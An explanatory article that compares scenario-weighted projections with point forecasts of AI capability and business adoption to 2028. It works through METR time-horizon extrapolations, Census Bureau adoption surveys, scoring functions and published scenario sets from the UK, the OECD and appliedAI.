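# Scenario-weighted projections and point forecasts of AI capability and adoption to 2028: how they are built and judged

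## What is a scenario-weighted projection, and how does it differ from a point forecast?

A point forecast of AI capability or adoption gives a single value or date for an unknown quantity. A scenario-weighted projection gives a probability distribution instead. To build one, the forecaster describes several ways the future could go (the scenarios), estimates the quantity separately for each, gives each scenario a weight between 0 and 1, and adds the weighted estimates together.

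The question of what share of US firms will be using AI at the end of 2028 illustrates the difference. The US Census Bureau surveys firms about their AI use every two weeks. *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a running table of the results by the consultancy Kent Applied, puts the national share at 17.3% in mid-November 2025 and 24.6% in early October 2026.

### One question, four answers

The share rose 7.3 percentage points in 46 weeks. A straight line through the values at the start and end of that period, extended 117 weeks to the end of 2028, reaches about 43%. This single number is a point forecast. It is easy to remember and check, but a reader cannot tell from it whether the forecaster would be surprised by 35% or only by something as far off as 70%, or what would make growth speed up or slow down.

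A single number can be quite accurate over short periods. The Census Bureau also asks firms whether they expect to use AI within six months. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a working paper on the Bureau's data, reports that answers from November 2025 to January 2026 implied that 22% of firms would be using AI six months later. The survey's figures for May to July 2026 ranged from 20.6% to 21.8%. The Federal Reserve (2026) found a similar match for the first half of 2025, when about 9% of firms planned to use AI and adoption at the end of June was in line with that. But firms know far more about their own next six months than about late 2028.

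A forecaster might instead give a **range**, such as "between 26% and 65%, with 80% probability". (From here on, the figures in this example are hypothetical.) The range shows how unsure the forecaster is, but not why, or whether the low end is more likely than the high end. Without the "80%", the range would mean very little, because nobody could tell how often such ranges should contain the outcome.

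Unweighted scenarios describe possible outcomes without assigning them probabilities. For example, the share of firms using AI might end near 29% if adoption stalls because most firms with a use for AI already have it, near 43% if adoption keeps its recent pace, or near 65% if AI arrives inside ordinary business software and firms take it up almost without deciding to. These scenarios give a planner causes to think about and early signs to watch for, but they do not help her decide how much money to set aside for each.

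Public bodies often publish in this form. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), written for British policymakers, describes five futures and treats their likelihood as out of scope. The OECD's *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* describes four, ranging from stalled to accelerated progress.

**Weighted scenarios.** Give the three stories weights of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, and spread each one's estimate over a band of values instead of a single figure:

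| Share of firms using AI, end of 2028 | If adoption stalls (weight 0.3) | If the pace holds (weight 0.5) | If adoption surges (weight 0.2) | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20–30% | 60% | 0% | 0% | 18% |
| 30–40% | 40% | 40% | 0% | 32% |
| 40–50% | 0% | 40% | 0% | 20% |
| 50–60% | 0% | 20% | 25% | 15% |
| 60–70% | 0% | 0% | 50% | 10% |
| 70–80% | 0% | 0% | 25% | 5% |

Each probability in the last column can be traced to the scenarios behind it. The 15% chance of a share above 60%, for instance, comes entirely from the surge scenario. A reader who finds a surge implausible can lower its weight and see how the probabilities change. The table cannot show whether the weights are reliable, because a guessed weight of 0.3 looks as exact as one based on evidence. It also gives zero probability to a share below 20% or above 80%, because none of the three scenarios includes such a share.

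### The terms

The combined column is a predictive distribution, a forecast that gives a probability to every possible value of the quantity. It can be reduced to a single number in several ways. The mode is the most likely value, here in the 30–40% band. The median is the value with half the probability on either side, here 40%. The mean is the probability-weighted average of all the values, here about 43% (close to the straight-line figure by coincidence). The mean is higher than the median because the surge stretches the distribution upwards.

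A quantile is the value below which a stated share of the probability lies, so the median is the 50% quantile. If the probability is spread evenly within each band, the 10% quantile is about 26% and the 90% quantile is 65%, which are the two ends of the range given earlier.

So three forecasters could hold the same beliefs and publish 35%, 40% and 43%. In *Risks and Uncertainty in Monetary Policy*, a study of how central banks forecast, Adrian, Luciani and colleagues (2026) make the related complaint that a point forecast often has to express both what is most likely and what matters most for a decision, and that a reader cannot separate the two afterwards.

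Each of the three middle columns is a conditional forecast, which assumes that one scenario occurs. The combined column is meant as an unconditional forecast, which takes all the scenarios into account. The two are easy to confuse. Adrian and colleagues point out that a central bank's main projection, the "baseline", is itself conditional, since it rests on assumptions about oil prices, foreign demand and much else. The British AI scenarios likewise assume no policy intervention by the UK government, so even with perfect weights, a forecast that combined them would still be conditional on that assumption.

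A scenario's weight is not automatically a probability, but it can be one if the scenarios exclude each other, together cover every possibility, and all rest on the same model of the world. The Government Office for Science says that its five scenarios are not mutually exclusive and that the real future will contain elements of each. Nobody could assign probabilities to them as they stand. It is disputed whether forecasters should try to build sets of scenarios that can be given probabilities.

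### Capability and adoption

Capability is what AI systems can do, as measured by tests or tasks. Adoption is how far people and organisations use them. The Government Office for Science treats the two as separate uncertainties because one can grow quickly while the other does not. Technical progress slows in both its "Slow Burn" and "Open Frontier" scenarios, but adoption stays limited in "Slow Burn" and becomes significant in "Open Frontier", with considerable job losses.

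The best-known measure of capability is the time horizon, which comes from METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), an organisation that tests AI systems. METR collects tasks, mostly in software, and records how long skilled people need for each. It then runs an AI system on the same tasks. The system succeeds less often on tasks that take people longer, and METR fits a curve to that decline. The task length at which the curve crosses 50% is the system's time horizon. A horizon of 12 hours means that the system succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person 12 hours, not that the system works for 12 hours.

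The Government Office for Science cites a rise from roughly 4 minutes to about 12 hours as of February 2026. It adds that the measure covers particular tasks at partial reliability and does not imply the same autonomy in other kinds of work. In May 2026, METR listed an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, and warned that readings above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The latest value is therefore a lower bound, which makes the trend harder to extend to 2028.

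The U.S. Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Methodology* (2026) describes the main US survey of adoption. Every year the Bureau draws a sample of about 1.2 million businesses with employees, leaving out farms, government bodies and a few other groups. It divides them into six panels and invites one panel of about 200,000 every two weeks, so each business receives an invitation every twelve weeks. Answering is voluntary. The Bureau weights the replies to correct for differences in response by state, sector and firm size. But if firms that like new technology are also more willing to fill in an online form, the weighted estimate will still be too high, and the published margins of error do not account for this bias.

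The latest value, for the two weeks to 1 November 2026, is 25.0%. That figure counts every firm equally, but large firms are much more likely to use AI. In the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), the share among firms with at least 250 employees was 37% when the national figure was just under 20%. The working paper on AI diffusion reports that 18% of firms used AI in the winter of 2025–26, or 32% when firms are weighted by their number of workers.

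A different survey can produce a very different figure. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia and found that 69% of firms were actively using AI. A forecast of "the share of firms using AI" is therefore of little use unless it names its survey.

Naming the survey may not be enough either, because the Census Bureau has changed its question twice in a year. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, reports that until the autumn of 2025 the Bureau asked whether a business used AI "in producing goods or services". From 17 November 2025 it asked about "any of its business functions", which includes office work such as drafting emails. Among firms with 250 or more employees, the share using AI rose from around 12% in September 2025 to around 30% by February 2026, and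 much of that jump must come from the broader question. A government shutdown had stopped the survey for the six weeks before the change, so the two series have no overlap from which to measure how much.

Then, from 19 October 2026, the Bureau replaced "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence or SI", adding the old name in brackets, to comply with a presidential order. IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* gives the first results. "Yes" fell from 24.6% to 24.2%, while "do not know" rose from 9.6% to 13.9%. Nobody has shown that the new name caused this. The published share includes "do not know" answers in its base. Among firms that gave a definite answer, "yes" rose from 27.2% to 28.1%, so whether adoption appears to have fallen or risen in those two weeks depends on whether the "do not know" answers are counted.

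A time horizon has no upper limit and can keep doubling as long as the systems improve, while a share of firms cannot exceed 100% and its growth usually slows well before that. A method of extrapolation that suits one measure may therefore be quite wrong for the other.

### Two traditions

Scenario planning began in military strategy, separately from probability forecasting. In the 1950s Herman Kahn, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, wrote out imagined sequences of events that could lead to nuclear war, for which there was almost no data. Pierre Wack brought the method into business at the oil company Royal Dutch Shell. His team's scenarios of the early 1970s included a sharp rise in the price of oil, and the 1973 oil shock made them famous. Wack wanted to change how managers thought about their market, and a scenario for that purpose needs to be coherent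 and surprising but doesn't need a probability.

Probability forecasting developed in fields where forecasts can be checked quickly and often. In the mid-1960s, weather forecasters across the United States began giving the public a percentage chance of rain, and a forecaster who does this daily soon has hundreds of forecasts to check against the weather. Economists followed in 1968, when, according to Adrian and colleagues, the American Statistical Association and the National Bureau of Economic Research launched the Survey of Professional Forecasters. Its organisers ask each economist for a point forecast and for the probabilities that growth will fall within given bands, then average the probabilities into a single distribution.

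Central banks came to produce both scenarios and probabilistic forecasts, but for the most part nobody connected the two. Staff at the Federal Reserve Board have written alternative scenarios alongside their main projection since at least 1995. The Bank of England began publishing "fan charts", which show the quantiles of a predictive distribution for inflation, in 1996.

In December 2007, the month the US recession began, the Federal Reserve Board's staff expected growth of 1.3% for 2008. They also prepared seven alternative scenarios, including a "credit crunch" in which output shrank by 0.4%, but attached no probabilities to them. Respondents to the Survey of Professional Forecasters put the chance of negative growth below 3%, but the survey gave no account of what might cause it. Neither forecast showed how likely a credit crunch was to make the economy shrink.

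Staff at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York were an exception. They weighted their scenarios by judgement and combined them into a distribution, and in December 2007 they put the chance of negative growth at roughly 15%. Adrian and colleagues attribute the better warning mainly to what the staff could see from dealing with the financial markets every day and supervising the largest banks, so the weighting alone does not explain it. Private forecasting firms such as Oxford Economics and Moody's Analytics have also long sold scenarios with probabilities attached, because their clients wanted a single figure that took the risks into account.

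## Why can a single number mislead when a field moves fast?

When a quantity keeps doubling, a small error in the assumed doubling time grows into a large error in the forecast. If a time horizon starts at H₀ hours and doubles every d days, then after t days it stands at

H(t) = H₀ × 2^(t/d)

If the starting value H₀ is 10% too high, the forecast is 10% too high at every date. An error in the doubling time d changes the number of doublings, so the percentage error grows the further ahead the forecast reaches.

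### Three doubling times

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026, and METR put its time horizon at 12 hours, to the nearest minute or so. The end of 2028 comes 1,060 days after that release. In its January 2026 update, METR (2026) gives three doubling times, which differ mainly in how far back the trend begins. Extending the 12 hours at each of these rates gives the following:

| Trend begins in | Doubling time | Doublings by the end of 2028 | Resulting time horizon | In working years of 2,000 hours |
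|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196.5 days | 5.4 | about 500 hours | 0.25 |
| 2023 | 130.8 days | 8.1 | about 3,300 hours | 1.7 |
| 2024 | 88.6 days | 12.0 | about 48,000 hours | 24 |

The longest doubling time is a little over twice the shortest, but the results differ by a factor of about 95.

The three figures show only how sensitive the answer is to the rate, and none of them is a forecast. All three are far above 16 hours, the limit up to which METR considers its measurements reliable, and none of METR's tasks is longer than 30 hours. METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the times for the rest. It also requires each task to be one coherent piece of work that can't easily be split up. It is hard to imagine a task like that taking one person 24 years, or to see how anyone would time it.

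Even a single trend gives a wide range of results. METR's confidence interval for the doubling time since 2023 runs from 107 to 161 days, which gives about 11,500 hours at the fast end and 1,150 at the slow end by the end of 2028. METR's previous set of tasks gave a doubling time of 165 days for the same period, on a mostly overlapping group of AI systems. That rate leads to about 1,000 hours instead of 3,300, so revising the tasks roughly tripled the result for 2028.

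The starting value is uncertain too. METR (2026) says in a note on its modelling choices that the confidence intervals often extend by a factor of two in both directions. Leaving out the publicly available tasks would cut the figure for Claude Opus 4.6 to 7 hours 11 minutes, and every result in the table would fall by the same 40%. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for errors in the human completion times and found that a systematic error could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, which is reassuring about the past trend, but even a 10% change has a large effect by 2028. A doubling time 10% shorter than 130.8 days would raise the result by 87%, and one 10% longer would lower it by 40%.

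Such errors can show up within a year. Early in 2026, the longest horizon METR had measured was about five hours. A METR employee recalls in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that the 2019 to 2025 trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. In November, METR published new measurements in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Faisal (2026), relying on a report by The Information, writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent systems such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the doubling time is now 3.6 months. If a work week is 40 hours, the old trend was too low by a factor of about two. The new measurements include longer tasks, so the comparison is rough.

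The rate of progress may also change. METR investigated AI development inside Anthropic and estimated that the company's models' scores on a combined index of benchmarks have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives the 95% confidence interval as 1.5 to 2.8. Anyone who publishes a single number for 2028 must make an assumption about whether that acceleration will last, and readers can't tell from the number alone what the forecaster assumed.

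### When mean, median and mode part

Suppose a forecaster gives the three results in the table weights of 0.45, 0.35 and 0.20, from slowest to fastest. (These weights are invented.) The mode is then 500 hours, the median 3,300 and the mean about 11,000, so the largest is about 22 times the smallest. In the earlier example of firms using AI, the same three summaries lay between 35% and 43%, because a share cannot exceed 100%.

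Almost nine tenths of the mean comes from the fastest trend, although that trend has only a one-in-five chance. If the forecaster moves half of that trend's weight to the middle trend, the mean drops to about 6,500 hours and the median doesn't change. But when the distribution consists of a few separate values, a small shift in weights can change the median sharply. Moving 0.06 of weight from the middle trend to the slowest, which raises the slowest from 0.45 to 0.51, hardly affects the mean but cuts the median from 3,300 hours to 500.

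The order of the arithmetic also matters. Averaging the three doubling times first, with the same weights, gives 152 days, and extending the trend once at that pace gives about 1,500 hours. Extending the trend separately for each doubling time and then averaging the results gives 11,000 hours. Fast growth adds far more hours than slow growth takes away, and averaging the doubling times first hides this.

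### What a point forecast reports

Gneiting (2011) argues in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* that anyone who requests a point forecast must specify either how they will score it or which feature of the predictive distribution they want, such as the mean or a particular quantile. Otherwise, nobody can tell whether the mean, the median or the mode is the best answer.

A scoring function for point forecasts is a formula that turns a forecast and an outcome into a penalty. Each common formula has its own best answer:

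- If the penalty is the squared error, the forecaster keeps her expected penalty lowest by reporting the mean. Squaring makes large misses very expensive, so she moves towards the extreme outcomes.
- If the penalty is the absolute error, she should report the median.
- If each hour of underestimate costs *a* and each hour of overestimate costs *b*, the best answer is the quantile at *a*/(*a* + *b*). When underestimates cost nine times as much, that is the 90% quantile.

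Here is how the three summaries of the invented distribution would do, in hours:

| Forecast | Feature | Chance of an exact hit | Expected absolute error | Root mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | Mode | 45% | 10,500 | 21,300 |
| 3,300 | Median | 35% | 10,200 | 20,100 |
| 11,000 | Mean | 0% | 14,800 | 18,600 |

Each forecast scores best under one formula, so a judge who picks the formula after seeing the forecasts can pick the winner. *Coherence and elicitability* (2013) warns that a scoring function that does not fit the feature reported may lead to "grossly misguided conclusions" about forecast quality.

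Readers also differ in how much each kind of error matters to them. A team that designs safety tests may find it much worse to underestimate an AI system than to overestimate it, and would want the 90% quantile, here 48,000 hours. A firm planning its use of contractors might care equally about both errors and want 3,300 hours. Each could work out its number from the full distribution, but not from the other's number.

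The mode, the most likely value, is hard to score. A scoring rule can reward an exact hit when there are only three possible results, but exact hits almost never happen on a continuous scale. *Order-Sensitivity and Equivariance of Scoring Functions* (2017) lists the mode among the features for which, in general, no scoring function makes the honest answer the uniquely best one. This is unfortunate because most people probably take a forecaster's date to be the most likely one.

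### Distributions with two peaks

Sometimes no single number summarizes a forecast well. In another invented example, a forecaster sees an even chance that insurers will stop covering damage caused by AI. The forecaster is certain that between 15% and 25% of US firms will be using AI at the end of 2028 if insurers stop, and between 50% and 60% if they don't. If the probability is spread evenly within each range, the mean is 37.5%, which is at least 12.5 percentage points away from every outcome the forecaster thinks possible.

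The median doesn't help, because every value from 25% to 50% has half of the probability on each side. The mode lies in whichever band has more weight, so a change from 49% to 51% in the chance of an insurers' retreat could move it by 35 points. A forecaster can report both values in one line, as "about 20% or about 55%, with even chances", and lose very little information.

A panel's combined forecast can have two peaks even when no member's own forecast does. If half the panel expects a stall and half expects a surge, the average of their answers falls between the two groups, and a newspaper that reports it as the panel's view is reporting a figure that every member would reject.

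### How readers mistook AI 2027

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group whose members include Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, published *AI 2027*, a detailed story in which AI systems overtake the best human programmers in 2027 and far surpass people in general soon afterwards. In AXRP's interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland says the group tried to describe what it thought most likely on the large questions. He adds that one could debate whether "most likely" meant the median or the mode for the dates.

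The most likely arrival year tends to come before the median because arrival dates usually have a long tail. An event that has not happened yet cannot happen before today, but it may be many decades away. When *AI 2027* appeared, Kokotajlo's median for artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he and Lifland mean AI at the level of top human experts, was 2028, and Lifland's was 2031.

AI Futures Project released a new forecasting model in December 2025, and several newspapers reported that the group's experts had delayed their date. The group's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* describes the errors in that coverage. The Guardian, The Independent and others had compared the old forecast's mode with the new model's result at "median parameters", the date it produces when every input is set to its median. That date can differ considerably from the median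 of the full simulation. Some articles also presented the new result as Kokotajlo's view, although the website had calculated it from Lifland's inputs, and some implied that the group had originally been confident about 2027.

The authors' forecasts did move later, though. Kokotajlo's median went from 2028 to December 2030 in nine months, and Lifland's from 2031 to January 2035. The group concedes that it had not reported its old medians or its new mode very prominently, and the year in the title probably added to the confusion.

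Reporting this revision as a failed prediction was a further mistake. A median of 2028 leaves half of the probability for later dates, so nothing that happened by January 2026 could refute it. A median also moves later automatically when time passes without the event, because the forecaster has to remove the probability she had placed on that period. This effect was probably small here, since a median of 2028 leaves little probability for the nine months after April 2025, so most of the shift must reflect a changed view. The story's other predictions have to be graded separately, one by one.

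Both men's medians had moved much further in earlier years. Kokotajlo's fell from roughly 2070 in 2018 to 2027 in late 2022, and Lifland's from 2060 in 2021 to 2031 in April 2025. Anyone planning around either man's median would have had to redo the plan several times.

### Different definitions, different dates

Two people may agree on a median date but have different milestones in mind. In late 2023, AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. It asked some when unaided machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, and others when every *occupation* would be fully automatable. The combined answers gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations.

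An occupation is roughly a bundle of tasks, so the date for occupations should be close to the date for tasks, and certainly not 69 years later. Both forecasts are now outdated, and they were unstable even when they were made. Just a year earlier, the same question about tasks had produced a date of 2060. A headline that reported either date as "when AI researchers expect machines to replace us" would have omitted that the date depended on how the question was worded.

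Time horizons also depend on definitions. Claude Opus 4.6 has a horizon of 12 hours at a 50% success rate, but only a little over an hour at 80%. The kind of work matters even more. In a note on the limits of the measure, METR (2026) reports that horizons in mathematics are fairly similar to those in software, while horizons for visual computer use are 40 to 100 times shorter. Claude 4.5 Sonnet had a horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in the real world.

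Naam bases a broader criticism on such gaps in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He cites OpenAI's data on its own research work, in which the length of task that AI could manage at 80% success grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than an extrapolation of METR's chart would predict. He argues that benchmarks favour tasks that a computer can mark as right or wrong, and that real work is messier. METR agrees that its tasks are cleaner than most paid work. A forecast that "AI will do year-long tasks by 2028" could therefore be right for METR's tasks but badly wrong for work inside a company.

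### The case for point forecasts

There are still good reasons to publish a single number, one of which is that it takes little effort. A forecaster can state a median in a sentence and update it every month, whereas a set of scenarios may take a team half a year. The AI Futures Project could reconstruct how its members' views changed from 2018 onwards because they had so often stated a median for AGI. It says it has more past data for this statistic than for any other.

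A single number is also easy to understand and act on. A budget, for example, needs one figure for software licences. Distributions are harder to explain, even to experienced readers. Adrian and colleagues recount that Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, reviewed the Bank of England's forecasting in 2024, criticised its fan charts as difficult to interpret and communicate, and recommended greater use of scenarios. Adrian and colleagues reply that a central bank needs both, but they do not claim that anyone has found a good way to present uncertainty to the public.

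A single number is also easier to check, because anyone can compare a forecast of 43% with the outcome. A forecaster who gave a surge a one-in-five chance can defend that probability whether or not the surge happens, so judging her probabilities takes many such forecasts.

The dangers described above mostly disappear over short periods, such as the six months covered by the US firms' expectations. Ninety days after the release of Claude Opus 4.6, METR's three doubling times give time horizons of about 16, 19 and 24 hours. The mean and median are then close, so any of the usual summaries would work for most purposes.

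A median from a good forecaster can also beat a set of scenarios with bad weights. In the earlier adoption example, the surge scenario had a weight of 0.2 and the combined median was 40%. If a team found the surge so vivid that it raised that weight to 0.7, leaving 0.1 for a stall and 0.2 for the present pace, the combined median would rise to about 61%. If the share then turned out to be 43%, a straight-line extrapolation would have been far more accurate than the team's projection.

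## How are the scenarios chosen and bounded?

A scenario-weighted projection can fail because of bad weights or a badly drawn set of scenarios, and no choice of weights can repair a bad set. To build a set, forecasters first fix the quantity and date to be forecast, then identify the drivers that are both important and uncertain, divide the range of possible futures into scenarios, and write a test that will show which scenario occurred.

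### From a quantity to a test

The quantity to forecast is chosen first because it determines which drivers matter. Whether insurers will cover damage caused by AI could strongly affect the share of firms using AI but hardly affect AI models' time horizons. The end date narrows the list further, since a forecaster working to 2028 can leave out drivers that need five years to take effect.

The Government Office for Science builds its scenarios around drivers that are both important and uncertain, which it calls "critical uncertainties". An important but predictable driver belongs in every scenario, so it can't distinguish one from another, and an uncertain but unimportant one only adds to the number of scenarios. The office's 2026 scenarios use six critical uncertainties: how capable AI becomes, who develops it and has access to it, how secure it is, how widely people adopt it, how many jobs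 it displaces, and how far countries cooperate.

Some drivers cause others. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, started with 25 candidate drivers for its scenario set *Advanced AI Possible Futures* and kept nine that were as independent of each other as possible. It dropped a global recession because a recession would act mainly through other drivers, such as by making it harder for AI developers to raise money. It dropped rapid AI adoption because it saw adoption as a result of what AI can do and how hard developers compete. The British set treats adoption as a driver. Treating adoption as a result is more useful for forecasting it, because a scenario that assumes high adoption can't help anyone estimate how likely high adoption is.

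Forecasters often generate scenarios by morphological analysis, giving each driver a few possible values and listing every combination. With two values each, five drivers give 32 combinations and nine give 512. For its first set of scenarios, in 2023, the Government Office for Science started with 32 combinations and discarded those whose parts did not fit together, leaving 13. Experts then voted for the five they judged most diverse and informative. The Centre for Future Generations started with 512 and looked for pairs and triplets of values that were inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, so that it could rule out many combinations at once. It grouped the rest into about ten storylines and revised them with help from 20 outside experts.

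The last step is to write a test, or resolution criterion. The same think tank defined each of its nine drivers, and some of the definitions would be easy to apply. A "multilateral AI safety agreement", for example, requires at least 20 countries or regions, including the US, the EU and China, to set up a binding framework that restricts the most powerful AI models. Others would be much harder to apply. "Automated AI R&D" requires AI agents to be able to speed up the whole research process at least threefold, but nobody can observe how fast the same company would have moved without the agents.

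### Overlaps and gaps

If scenarios overlap, their weights can add up to more than 100%. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a forecaster sees a 30% chance of a surge in adoption, a 40% chance of a crash in AI share prices, and a 10% chance of both, which leaves 40% for neither. If her three scenarios are "surge", "crash" and "neither", their weights add up to 110%, because she has counted the futures with both events twice. Scaling the weights down to total 100% would hide the mistake but lower "neither" to 36%, when she believes it is 40%. She needs four scenarios: both (10%), a surge alone (20%), a crash alone (30%) and neither (40%).

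Scenarios can also leave gaps between them or at the extremes. The three in the first section's adoption example left no chance of a share above 80%. A forecaster can fill the gap with a residual scenario, "none of these". If this scenario has a weight of 0.1 and its probability is spread evenly from 0% to 100%, the other three weights each shrink by a tenth and the chance of a share above 80% rises from zero to 2%.

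The residual is awkward to use, though, because it needs its own estimate of the quantity and there is no story to base one on. Its weight is a guess at how much the forecaster has failed to imagine, and a planner can't prepare for it specifically. It is most useful as a warning. If events keep fitting none of the named scenarios, the forecaster has to revise the set.

Another solution is to divide a single scale at fixed points. A forecaster could define three scenarios by whether the time horizon doubles in less than four months, in four to twelve months, or more slowly. These scenarios cover every possibility without overlapping. Dividing the scale of the forecast quantity itself would also meet both conditions, but it would add nothing, because the weight on a scenario such as "more than 60% of firms use AI" is already the forecast.

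### Three designs without weights

The OECD orders its four scenarios by how fast AI capabilities progress up to 2030. If progress stalls, AI systems can do a range of tasks that take people hours. If it slows, they can do well-defined tasks that take people hours or days. If it continues, they can do many professional digital tasks that take people a month. If it accelerates, they match or surpass people at cognitive work in general. The paper also scores each scenario from 1 to 5 on nine scales, including language, creativity and physical manipulation, and adds two variants of each scenario, such as a "Forgetful AI" that progresses rapidly but remains poor at learning and remembering.

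Placing the scenarios along a single line makes it possible to avoid overlaps, but their summary descriptions still overlap. A system that handles tasks of several hours would fit both "stalls" and "slows". The stalled scenario also assumes roughly the capabilities of October 2025, when the evidence ends. METR's measured time horizons have since risen several-fold, so a stall would now have to begin from a higher level.

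The British set groups its five scenarios into three capability trajectories. "Slow Burn" and "Open Frontier" share the slowest, and only "Take-Off" follows the fastest. The two scenarios on the middle trajectory have nearly the same technology but very different labour markets. In "Augmented Growth" people stay involved in most tasks and many new jobs appear, while in "Transformation Economy" firms replace people in most tasks and much of the profit goes abroad. A forecaster could therefore assign weights in two stages, first to the speed of progress and then to how society uses the technology.

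None of the Government Office for Science's five scenarios combines highly capable AI with low adoption, a possibility that an adoption forecast needs to cover. The office generally assumes that more capable AI leads to more adoption, though it acknowledges that legal, organisational or cultural barriers could keep adoption low. In "Slow Burn", "a small proportion of firms" adopt AI, at about the pace of electrification. Adoption reaches around half of businesses in "Augmented Growth", at the pace of smartphones, and a majority in "Transformation Economy". These shares are hard to check because the office names no survey for them, and the surveys described earlier disagree on whether most firms already use AI.

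The Centre for Future Generations openly chose its scenarios for their usefulness. It left out the case in which powerful AI models are freely downloadable but no large-scale misuse occurs, "not because it is unlikely" but because misuse matters more for policy and the set had to stay small. That is reasonable for a planning exercise, but anyone who divided 100% probability among the remaining scenarios would overstate the risk of misuse.

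Another of the think tank's exclusions may have removed more than intended. Unless there is an international agreement, it rules out any future in which one developer leads all others by at least a year while the best American developer is less than a year ahead of the best Chinese one. Both conditions can hold, though they sound contradictory, if a Chinese developer is at least a year ahead of everyone else. Read literally, the rule therefore excludes that future. The think tank considered assigning likelihoods to its scenarios but decided against it.

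### What changed in the British set

An annex to the 2026 report compares the new scenarios with the first set, which the Government Office for Science developed in 2023 and published in April 2025. (The annex dates that earlier report to January 2024.) The scores run from 1 to 5:

| 2026 scenario | Closest earlier scenario | Changes in score |
|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | AI Disappoints | Access from 1 to 2, adoption from 2 to 1 |
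| Open Frontier | AI Wild West | Capability from 3 to 1 |
| Augmented Growth | None (it replaces Unpredictable Advanced AI) | New |
| Transformation Economy | AI Disrupts the Workforce | Adoption from 3 to 5 |
| Take-Off | AI on a Knife Edge | Safety from 4 to 1, global cooperation from 2 to 1 |

Some of these changes are corrections. The authors raised adoption in "Transformation Economy" because AI could hardly displace workers on a large scale unless many firms used it, which was just as true in 2023. Other changes reflect what happened between the two versions. The authors renamed "AI Disappoints" because they no longer thought AI was likely to disappoint conclusively, even if the highest capabilities take longer to arrive. They added "Augmented Growth" to balance risks with opportunities, and merged two scenarios about dangerous advanced AI to make room for it.

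The scale has also changed. In the 2026 set, even a capability score of 1 means AI that is substantially more capable than the AI of 2026, so a 1 refers to different technology in the new set than in the old one. The new report also gives "Slow Burn" two different access scores, 2 in the annex and 3 in the scenario itself. A department that had privately given "AI Wild West" a 20% chance could not transfer that figure to "Open Frontier" and would have to make a new estimate.

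### A weighted set in full: the appliedAI outlook

The appliedAI Institute's *Preparing for the Age of AI* is an online outlook for European decision-makers and, unlike the three sets above, it has weights. The institute, which is based in Germany, issued version 1.0 in March 2026 and last updated the page on 6 August. It describes three "projections" for the next 36 months:

- **Plateau (5%).** AI improves only marginally, and most change comes from wider use of what already exists.
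- **Continued Pace (50%).** AI improves at roughly the pace of recent years.
- **Accelerated Pace (45%).** Progress compounds, in part because AI helps to develop better AI.

The institute uses its weighted projections to sort 33 policy measures into those worth taking in any case, those needed in either of the two faster projections (combined weight 95%), and those needed only in the fastest (45%).

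The three projections differ only in the speed of capability progress. Adoption, policy and society's response are treated as consequences of that speed, which in principle makes the design a good starting point for an adoption forecast. The end date is less clear. The outlook covers 2026 to 2029, but "the next 36 months", on a page that the institute keeps updating, could end in March 2029, in August 2029 or on a date that moves with each update.

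The institute calls the projections mutually exclusive and collectively exhaustive, on the grounds that one of them "will most closely describe what actually happens". Something is always closest, so this rule does guarantee a winner. But it leaves somebody to judge closeness afterwards, and that can be difficult with several drivers. The outlook has four:

1. whether progress comes from scaling up present designs or from new ones
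2. how reliably AI agents can carry out long tasks on their own
3. how far AI automates software engineering and AI research
4. how quickly humanoid robots become cheap and useful

Each of the four drivers has a slow, a middle and a fast version, which makes 81 combinations. All four drivers move at the same speed in only three of them. If AI does most AI research by 2029 but robots still have batteries that last only one to four hours, the judge has to decide which driver counts for more. The institute calls the automation of research the "swing factor" between its two faster projections, but it doesn't otherwise rank the drivers.

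The institute included a driver only if it was highly uncertain over the 36 months, affected the speed of progress, and could be observed through signals. It therefore left out data centre construction, which it treats as a fixed condition, and regulation, which it thinks affects deployment more than capability. Both still appear among the signals, with investment in computing listed under the first driver and regulation under robotics. The number of companies using AI agents is also a signal, although adoption is supposed to be a consequence.

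### From signals to weights

The outlook tracks 21 signals, such as benchmark scores, robot prices and the share of code that AI writes. Each has a current reading, and most have a direction, such as "trending toward P3" (the fastest projection). AI systems find the news and write the readings, and people at the institute review them. The institute warns that some developments may be missing or misinterpreted.

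The review missed some problems in the outlook. The outlook puts the 2026 investment of the largest US cloud companies at over $600 billion in one place and at $350 billion or more in another. It also extends an old seven-month doubling time to predict that AI will manage two-week tasks by 2029. Recent systems can already finish tasks of about one work week, so two weeks is only one doubling away.

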